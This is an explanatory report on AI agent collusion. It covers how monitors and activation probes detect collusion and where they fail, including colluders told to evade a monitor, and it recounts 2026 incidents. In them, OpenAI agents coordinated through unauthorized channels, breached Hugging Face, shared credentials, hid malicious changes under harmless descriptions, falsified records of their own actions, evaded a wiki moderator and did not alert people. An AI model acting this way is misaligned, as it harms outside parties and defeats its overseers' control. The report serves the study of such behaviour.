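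After the vote, an investigator could find nearly all the successful attempts by flagging every committee in which someone voted for the worse option. This is almost circular, because those votes are what made the attempts successful. The rule can't flag anything before the vote, when the company could still prevent the harm. It also does badly when honest agents make the same choice. In a second task, boards decided whether to accept flawed code, and honest boards sometimes accepted it too. With a limit of one false alarm per 100 honest runs, the rule caught only 15% of the collusion.

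A message that proposes hiding a fault is much better evidence of an agreement, though agents in Colosseum often planned to collude and then did not. The absence of such a message proves little. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the worse option in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman had another model label the position expressed in each message, then trained a classifier on the labels. At the same false-alarm limit, the classifier caught 5% of attempts on the committees and 36% on the code boards. Attempts without a public trace mostly failed and made up only 19% of the successful ones, so public messages are better evidence of successful collusion than of collusion in general.

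A model that reads transcripts can also see collusion everywhere. Rose and colleagues had several models monitor 40 blackjack games, in half of which two of the four players secretly shared information about the cards. Qwen3-32B flagged one collusive game and no honest ones. The results for Claude Sonnet 5 depended on what the researchers gave it:

| What Claude Sonnet 5 received | Collusive games flagged | Honest games flagged |
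|---|---|---|
| No specific guidance | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| A description of the cheating | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Examples from committee discussions | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The description and examples from similar games | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The perfect score in the last row required knowing in advance what the collusion would look like. A company worried about a new kind of collusion is in a situation closer to one of the first three rows.

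A model's activations might reveal collusion that leaves no trace in the text. But most companies that pay to use a developer's closed model can't read its activations, because they don't have access to the model's internals.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Models trained on similar data tend to give the same answers, including the same wrong ones, even when they have no contact with each other. This is the main alternative to collusion as an explanation for suspicious agreement, and several studies have measured how strong the effect is.

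*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models using public test results from Hugging Face and HELM. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the Hugging Face data and 60% in the HELM data, at least about double what the baselines predicted. For two closely related Llama models, the figure was 97%. More accurate models also made more similar errors, which is a problem for companies because they would naturally choose accurate models as reviewers.

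In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Models also make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

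Correlations this high can make innocent reviewers look guilty. If two reviewers each miss a share *p* of faults, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, they both miss the same fault with probability:

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of faulty tasks. Out of 1,000 faulty tasks, both would pass 10 if their errors were independent, 28 if the errors had a correlation of 0.2, and 79 if the correlation were 0.77. The 0.77 figure is only an illustration because it comes from forecasting errors, not missed faults. An investigator who assumed independence would expect 10 and, on finding 79, would probably suspect collusion.

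A better baseline comes from other models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes all the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and measures how often both give the same wrong answer. It then estimates what to expect from the pair's own error rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, and from *h*, the probability that two wrong answers from the remaining models match. If the two models err independently, the expected share is:

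*p₁p₂* ÷ (*p₁* + *p₂* − *p₁p₂*) × *h*

With error rates of 20% each and *h* = 0.6, the expected share is 0.04 ÷ 0.36 × 0.6, or about 6.7%. If a pair gives the same wrong answer in 15% of such cases, its error rates and the usual wrong answers don't fully explain the overlap. The excess could still come from a common ancestor rather than collusion, as with the two Llama models. It would be more suspicious if it appeared only after the two agents had been in contact.

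### Four comparisons for a sound test

A test for collusion therefore needs comparisons in which the agents have the same shared training but cannot coordinate. It also needs comparisons that show whether the agents' behaviour depends on their partner and their aim.

| Comparison | What the evaluator keeps the same | Result that suggests collusion | Another explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
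| No communication | The agents and their tasks | They pass fewer faults with the channel closed | The messages also carried useful information |
| Independent agents | The models and tasks | Copies that never met share fewer errors | The acquainted agents had other experiences that changed them |
| Different partner model | The reviewer and the work | The reviewer becomes stricter | The new partner's faults are easier to see |
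| Honest task of equal difficulty | The channel and the number of messages | The suspicious pattern disappears | The honest task was easier after all |

Suppose a reviewer model lets through 40 of 100 faults planted in its usual writer's work. It lets through 38 when the two can't exchange messages, and a fresh copy of the reviewer with no previous contact with the writer lets through 37. The reviewer almost certainly has a blind spot for these faults. If the last two numbers were 15 and 12, contact with the writer would be the more likely cause.

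Closing a channel can affect more than collusion because it also stops agents from sharing useful information, as in the fraud simulation. Replacing the reviewer's partner raises a similar problem, because a different model also writes different code. The evaluator can avoid this by showing the reviewer identical code and changing only the named author. This wouldn't detect collusion by a reviewer that recognizes its partner's style, so a thorough test would also swap the real writers.

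The honest task used for comparison matters most to anyone building a collusion detector. Agents that work closely together for a good purpose also message each other privately, divide up roles and support each other's proposals. Unless some of the honest examples include all of these behaviors, the detector may learn to recognize teamwork rather than collusion.

The evaluator also needs enough tasks. With 100 in each condition, a drop from 40% to 30% is only about 1.5 standard errors and could easily be chance. With 400 in each, the same drop would be about three standard errors.

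### NARCBench

NARCBench, a benchmark that Rose and colleagues published in April 2026 and later revised, tests whether agents' activations can reveal collusion. The researchers use probes, small classifiers trained to tell one kind of activation from another, to score how much each agent's internal state resembles a colluder's. They use five methods to combine information from all the agents and judge whether the group is colluding. One method takes the highest score, and another compares the two highest scores with the two lowest.

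The researchers trained the probes using committees of four agents that voted on 50 cases in 17 fields, such as medical ethics and hiring. Each case ran once with honest agents and once with two of the four given secret instructions and a private channel. The researchers kept only the 36 collusive runs in which those two both voted as instructed and showed some sign of coordinating. They then applied the probes, without further training, to the blackjack games and to six new kinds of scenario, including sabotaged code reviews, stock manipulation and slanted news reports.

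They report the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen collusive run a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If three collusive runs score 9, 7 and 4 and three honest ones score 8, 3 and 2, the collusive run scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7 ÷ 9, or 0.78.

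On the familiar committee task, the best methods reached 1.00 for all four open models tested. The table shows averages over the five methods on the other tasks.

| Task | GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 0.71 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New kinds of scenario | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Rose and colleagues emphasize that the best method on each model scored 0.99 to 1.00 at blackjack, but a company would have to choose its method beforehand. For GPT-OSS, the method that scored 0.99 compares whole patterns of activation across agents, and the other four scored between 0.40 and 0.77. On the new scenarios with Qwen3, that method scored 0.48, the lowest of the five. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With two colluders among eight Qwen3 agents, the five methods scored 0.45 to 0.64 on the new scenarios.

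A detector can have a good AUROC and still be a poor alarm, because AUROC measures how well it ranks collusive runs above honest ones, regardless of the alarm threshold. With Llama, the model on which detection worked best, the best method caught 38% of collusion in the new scenarios at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Even that 1% is uncertain, because the benchmark has only 36 honest runs of these scenarios. Staying under 1% therefore means having no false alarms in those runs, and zero in 36 is compatible with a true rate of up to 8%, at 95% confidence.

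### Instructed to collude, or colluding

All of NARCBench's colluders had instructions to collude, and none of its honest agents did. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it. To address this, Rose and colleagues varied the wording and gave all the agents the same final question. They also trained a control probe to tell two random halves of the honest agents apart, and it couldn't. But neither half had received an instruction to collude, so this control doesn't show whether the main probe was detecting one.

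Mohsin and Rahman tested collusion detectors on agents that received the same secret instructions as colluders, plus a note saying that the agents had decided not to go along. A probe built using NARCBench's method could not distinguish these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). They also rebuilt another published detector, which looks for agents whose internal state differs from normal. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of agents that had coordinated honestly in private.

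A probe trained with refusers among the honest examples separated refusers from colluders perfectly and caught 86% of collusion attempts before the vote, at a 1% false-alarm rate. But when the researchers removed the secret instructions and private messages from the text and had the model process the same public messages again, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61, though some of that fall may come from giving the probe unfamiliar input. On the code task and with two other models, it fell only to between 0.75 and 0.80, so the secret instruction seems to explain most of the result but not all.

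To isolate the decision to collude, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same instructions and let each choose whether to take part. A probe trained on these choices distinguished agents that joined from those that refused in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98. A version trained on more honest examples caught 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Its worst false alarms were honest agents that had agreed with each other in private. Activations therefore contain some information about an agent's choice, but the probe can mistake teamwork for collusion.

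A company would often want to know whether an agent holds a secret instruction, for instance after someone has hacked the agent. A goal acquired in training is harder to find because no instruction exists. Mohsin and Rahman trained such a goal into some agents' weights, and the probe trained on refusers ranked those agents above the controls almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). But at the threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, it also flagged 21% to 28% of the control runs.

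The evidence is weaker for collusion that nobody instructed. Rose and colleagues applied their probes to 480 rounds of the approval game, in which reviewers often approve work without the log the rules require. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best reached 0.73. The labels may partly explain these results, because the researchers counted 229 rounds in which at least one agent broke the rule, but their definition of collusion requires two.

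The two teams also disagree about how visible this behaviour is. Rose and colleagues found explicit talk of collusion in only 2 of those 229 rounds, but they looked at the agents' justifications and private reflections. Mohsin and Rahman, using episodes from the original study, found that agents discussed collusion openly in their shared channel. On these episodes, a simple word-counting classifier scored 0.89, while their probe scored 0.50. A company looking for this kind of collusion might do better to read the messages first.

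### Ten cases in 10,000

Suppose 10 of 10,000 conversations are collusive, and a detector flags 90% of the collusive conversations and 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 9 collusive conversations and about 500 honest ones, so under 2% of its flags would be correct. In a test with equal numbers of collusive and honest conversations, about 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

In general, if a share *b* of conversations is collusive, and the detector flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of the honest ones, the share of its flags that are right is:

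*bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Because collusion is so rare here, lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than catching the one case the detector misses.

| False-alarm rate | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

Mohsin and Rahman's decision probe, which catches 45% of collusion at a 1% false-alarm rate, would find four or five of the ten cases and raise about 100 false alarms. The false-alarm rate also may not hold in new settings. When they moved their stronger probe between the committee and code tasks, a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. Confirming a rate as low as 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest runs with no false alarms.

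A second detector helps much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two detectors like the first one err independently and a flag requires both, false alarms drop from 500 to 25, and about a quarter of flags are right. If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, about 390 false alarms remain, and still only about 2% of flags are right. This can happen when both detectors are language models that flag the same honest teamwork.

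A flag that is right 2% of the time can't justify an accusation, but it reduces how much an investigator has to read. By reading the 509 flagged conversations, the investigator finds 9 of the 10 cases without reading the other 9,491, and could then rerun the suspicious ones with the channel closed or the partner replaced. If only 50 transcripts a week reach a person, as on Anthropic's internal platform, reading all 509 would still take about ten weeks.

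### Models that recognize a test

All these rates come from tests, and models can often distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on six models, and the probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the models' internal states differ between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the models behave differently as a result.

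If a model recognizes that it is being tested, the measured rate of collusion could be too high or too low. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. The models that formed vending machine cartels reportedly knew they were in a simulation, so the second possibility could apply to collusion.

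It is unclear how much test recognition matters in practice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews the recent evidence. In one 2026 study, reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked that they were being tested. In another, recognizing a test and acting on that recognition were separate abilities. But one outside evaluator withheld its assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

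Direct evidence about collusion is limited. Rose and colleagues told agents that they were being evaluated, and the agents still colluded. Four of the five detection methods became slightly less accurate. But these agents had been instructed to collude, so the result is weak evidence of what a model does when it is free to choose. Mohsin and Rahman instead warned agents about a monitor. At a fixed threshold, the share of collusion attempts that their probe caught fell from 87% to 71%, and to 55% when colluders were also told to evade it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

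The possible error can be large. If agents recognize a share *a* of tests, collude at rate *u* when they don't recognize the test and at rate *t* when they do, the evaluator measures:

(1 − *a*) × *u* + *a* × *t*

Suppose agents collude in 10% of the runs they take to be real, and recognize half of all tests. If they never collude in a test they recognize, the evaluator measures 5%. If they treat those tests as a game and collude in 30% of them, the evaluator measures 20%. A measured rate of 5% could mean that agents collude in anywhere from 0 to 10% of the runs they take to be real if they recognize half of all tests, or from 0 to 50% if they recognize nine in ten.

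Test recognition is a bigger problem in groups, because one agent that recognizes the test can tell the others. If each of five agents independently has a 20% chance of recognizing it, the chance that at least one does is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). The chance is probably lower for copies of one model, since they would tend to notice or miss the same clues.

Researchers can check whether recognizing a test affects how often agents collude by running the same task in a more and a less realistic version, for instance with files from real projects in one and obviously invented files in the other. If agents recognize the test much less often in the realistic version but collude about as often, recognition is probably not driving the result. Comparing runs in which agents mention a test with runs in which they don't is not enough, because the scenarios they recognize may also differ in other ways.

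## Coordination among agents outside collusion tests in 2026

In 2026, large groups of OpenAI's agents coordinated in at least two cases where nobody was testing for collusion. In May and June, agents filled a little-used German wiki with notes to one another, though OpenAI had apparently given them no permission to post on websites. In July, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation, but they found their own way to communicate.

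### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed public account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. OpenAI chose the period covered, in practice 7 to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day, according to Fortune (2026).

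OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program using one specified flaw. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. Many agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a service they all shared. On 8 July, one of them left a message there asking for ideas, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

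By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that its models communicated through unauthorized channels and attributes the incident mainly to one internal research model. METR estimates that about 95% of the attackers were copies of that model and about 5% of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

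### Roles, information and doubts

The agent that started the board was running out of budget when a newcomer with the same task and far more budget introduced itself. The first agent handed over its notes, and the newcomer became the main organizer. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that could be traced to this organizer, directly or through others. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%. Other agents took over as coordinators once the attack began.

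Most messages were not orders. About 37,000 shared information or ideas and 19,000 asked questions or made requests, while fewer than 4,000 dealt mainly with coordination. As they worked, the agents also developed rules that let an agent claim a task, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 began using cryptographic signatures.

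These rules worked better in some cases than in others. One agent waited for a missing colleague, announced a countdown, and took over the colleague's job only when nobody objected. Another agent gave the board about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead.

Agents also shared some ethical doubts. One found email credentials and asked on the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent complied. The agent that objected appears, from its handle, to be the one that had found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for everyone.

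Such restraint was rare. One agent refused to join the attack because it was malicious, but many others recognized that the attack was outside their task and continued. One of those that continued reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Some took their concerns to the board instead, as if it had authority over them.

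### Why the agents attacked

The agents were trying to cheat on their tasks. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they had a universal cheat within four hours. But they believed the benchmark's scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached in an unintended way. They hoped data at Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked.

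METR had an AI classify why 100 agents joined the attack in its busiest hour, and each agent could have several reasons. The AI found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It also found that 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

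The belief about the scorer was wrong. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not switched on any check of the transcripts, so an agent could have cheated and passed without the attack by submitting the answer it already had.

Many agents helped others without clear benefit to themselves. Some risked failing their own task to run an experiment that could only help the rest, usually because they thought they had already spoiled their chances. One had a large budget left and still concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The investigators noticed no free-riding and few explicit trades. By contrast, members of the vending machine cartels kept cheating on one another. An agent that passes an ExploitGym task doesn't lower anyone else's score, so these agents had much less reason to betray the group.

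Training may also explain some of the cooperation. One researcher pointed out that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain settings, and they may have taken messages on the board for legitimate instructions. METR did not investigate this because causes in training were outside its agreed scope.

The evidence about motives is also weak because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they cannot rule out that it misled them deliberately. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had described a malicious change as harmless. The counts of messages and participants are therefore more reliable than the conclusions about what agents wanted or whom they meant to deceive.

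### A public wiki as a message board

After the Hugging Face attack, researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen of the Nightingale collective searched the internet for traces of other AI agents. They published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on 4 September. According to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, they had found about 18,000 posts on DSEWiki, a German programming wiki with only about 20 edits in the previous decade.

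Willison's timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026) begins with the first posts on 24 May. A human moderator removed some of them on 2 June. Agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. When they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they created backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. Activity stopped on 22 June and resumed briefly in early July.

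The posts and their timing are public, but their authorship was at first an inference. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI often uses. Neither fact is conclusive, since other companies use the same cloud and an agent can claim to come from anywhere. OpenAI has since settled the question by acknowledging this wiki, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

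Other conclusions are still inferences. The researchers think that the agents had to look things up on the web within a time limit and left one another answers to save time. The posts support this, but the researchers couldn't read the agents' private reasoning. They also don't know how many agents took part. The article *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* counts 3,700 names that agents gave themselves, but an agent could use several names or choose one that others were using. It is also unclear how they all found this wiki. Willison suggests that training may have taught later agents where to look, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

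Von Arx and colleagues write that the agents colluded to share answers, study their environment and get around its restrictions. They use "collude" to mean cooperation that broke the limits of the task, whether or not the agents hid it. Clark (2026), a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 472* that the case is less severe than the July attack but still worrying.

### OpenAI's response and later findings

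Reuters, as Willison quotes it, reported that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks without disclosing it. Four unnamed people said that others inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen the investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Willison finds a cover-up hard to understand, because the evidence was on public websites.

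Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports further findings by the Nightingale collective, whose members think these agents were not the ones that attacked Hugging Face. According to Axios, OpenAI has acknowledged only the German wiki and has promised a framework for disclosing such incidents. The other sites are mostly unconfirmed.

Fortune (2026) reports that Representative Ryan promised hearings if the Democrats won the House in November. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering questions from the EU. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of future incidents to examine whether copies of a model colluded and to trace the behaviour to particular training runs. In its own investigation of the July attack, METR could examine collusion but could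 not trace the behaviour to training runs.

### Whether these cases were collusion

Both cases meet most of the conditions that researchers have proposed for collusion. Secrecy is the main exception.

| Condition | Hugging Face | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more agents | About 1,200 on the board, about 700 in the attack | Unknown number, using 3,700 names |
| Coordination | Assignments, shared files, vetoes | Shared answers and backup pages |
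| Breached rule | OpenAI's limits on the task, and Hugging Face's security | Apparently OpenAI's ban on posting, and the moderator's decisions |
| Cost to others | Hugging Face lost control of private data, and OpenAI's test was compromised | A moderator had to clean up, and the task no longer measured individual work |
| Concealment from people | Little evidence, apart from misleading labels | None needed to read the posts |

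Nearly all the attackers were copies of one model, but each had its own task, memory and score. They count as separate parties because the definitions of collusion require two agents, not two models. It is harder to tell whether the copies coordinated or reached the same idea separately, but their timing suggests coordination. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, and over 90% took part soon afterwards.

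A comparison with agents that never found the board would be stronger evidence. METR had transcripts only from agents that had used the board, so it could not measure how many would have attacked Hugging Face on their own. Even that comparison could mislead, because the agents that found the board were often already looking for a way to cheat.

In Shanghai AI Lab's fraud simulation, the agents followed their operators' instructions. The July agents broke their instructions, which were to use only the specified flaw, so they were colluding against the company they worked for as well as against an outsider. The wiki posts discussed ways around OpenAI's restrictions, so at least some of those agents apparently knew they were exceeding their limits too.

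The July agents used a channel that OpenAI had not authorized, but they made little visible effort to hide it from people. They mostly tried to deceive the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of an agent's own actions, all of which were small tests as far as the investigators could tell. Agents frequently tried to avoid automated security checks, and some submitted malicious changes to Hugging Face under harmless descriptions. Anyone could read the wiki posts, so a definition of collusion that requires secrecy would exclude them.

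The score-based definition by Foxabbott and colleagues fits the July case badly. It requires at least two agents to score higher. METR found no sign that the agents had discovered a general way to get past the scorer by 13 July, and it did not establish their final scores. Under this definition, agents that gave up their own chances for the group would look more like victims than colluders, even though they volunteered.

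The agents' goal in the July attack came from the benchmark, which rewarded them for passing, and they seem to have targeted Hugging Face only to reach that goal. The attack therefore resembles the approval experiment, in which reviewers broke a rule that conflicted with their reward, more than it resembles a conspiracy among models with a hidden aim.

### What the laboratory tests would have predicted

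| Case | Agents that could collude | Who set the goal | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Lab's fraud simulation | 10 in a standard run | Researchers told them to commit fraud | Provided |
| Nakamura and colleagues' main experiment | 2 | Researchers set a team task, and in one condition told the pair to favour itself | Provided |
| Approval experiment | 2 | Researchers set a reward that clashed with a rule | Provided |
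| Vending machine games | 3 | Andon Labs told them to make money | Provided |
| Hugging Face | About 1,200 | OpenAI set the tasks, and the agents chose the attack | Agents created it |
| German wiki | Unknown | OpenAI apparently set a timed task, and the agents chose to share answers | Agents repurposed a public site |

None of these tests would have predicted the whole sequence. The approval experiment most resembles the beginning of the sequence, because its reviewers also put their reward ahead of a rule. The experiments on protecting other models from shutdown would have predicted some of the unrewarded help. But a test that gives agents a channel can't show whether they would look for one on their own.

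Small tests are also unlikely to catch the start of a message board. Only one agent has to start it, and then the others only have to join. If one agent in 5,000 would start one, the chance that at least one agent does so is about 2% in a test with 100 agents (1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰) and about 98% in a run of 20,000 agents.

Joining is much easier to test. An evaluator could give a single agent an impossible task, let it find a message board where simulated peers have posted, and count how often it joins in or reports the board to a person. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack took off, over 90% joined in. Even if an ordinary agent joined half as often, 50 runs would be enough to detect the behavior. The test doesn't need a large group, and it would measure the step through which one agent's idea became an attack by hundreds.

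OpenAI's own operations provided better warnings than any published test. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company blames a failure of alignment as much as a failure of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

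In one of these episodes, on 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage in the service they shared. OpenAI paused some evaluations and switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the old messages. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, and within about 20 hours of the first runs that METR examined, new agents were posting to one another again. This was almost an experiment, because OpenAI had removed the messages but left the impossible tasks and the incentive to cheat in place. In the approval experiment, erasing the agents' memories ended joint rule-breaking, but the reward had also stopped.

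OpenAI says in its technical report that its product guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe, and it plans to monitor its agents' reasoning more closely. The July agents ran with reduced safeguards, and METR thinks the missing cyberattack filters would probably have blocked many of their actions. Such filters would have had less to detect on the German wiki, where agents could help one another cheat just by posting an answer.
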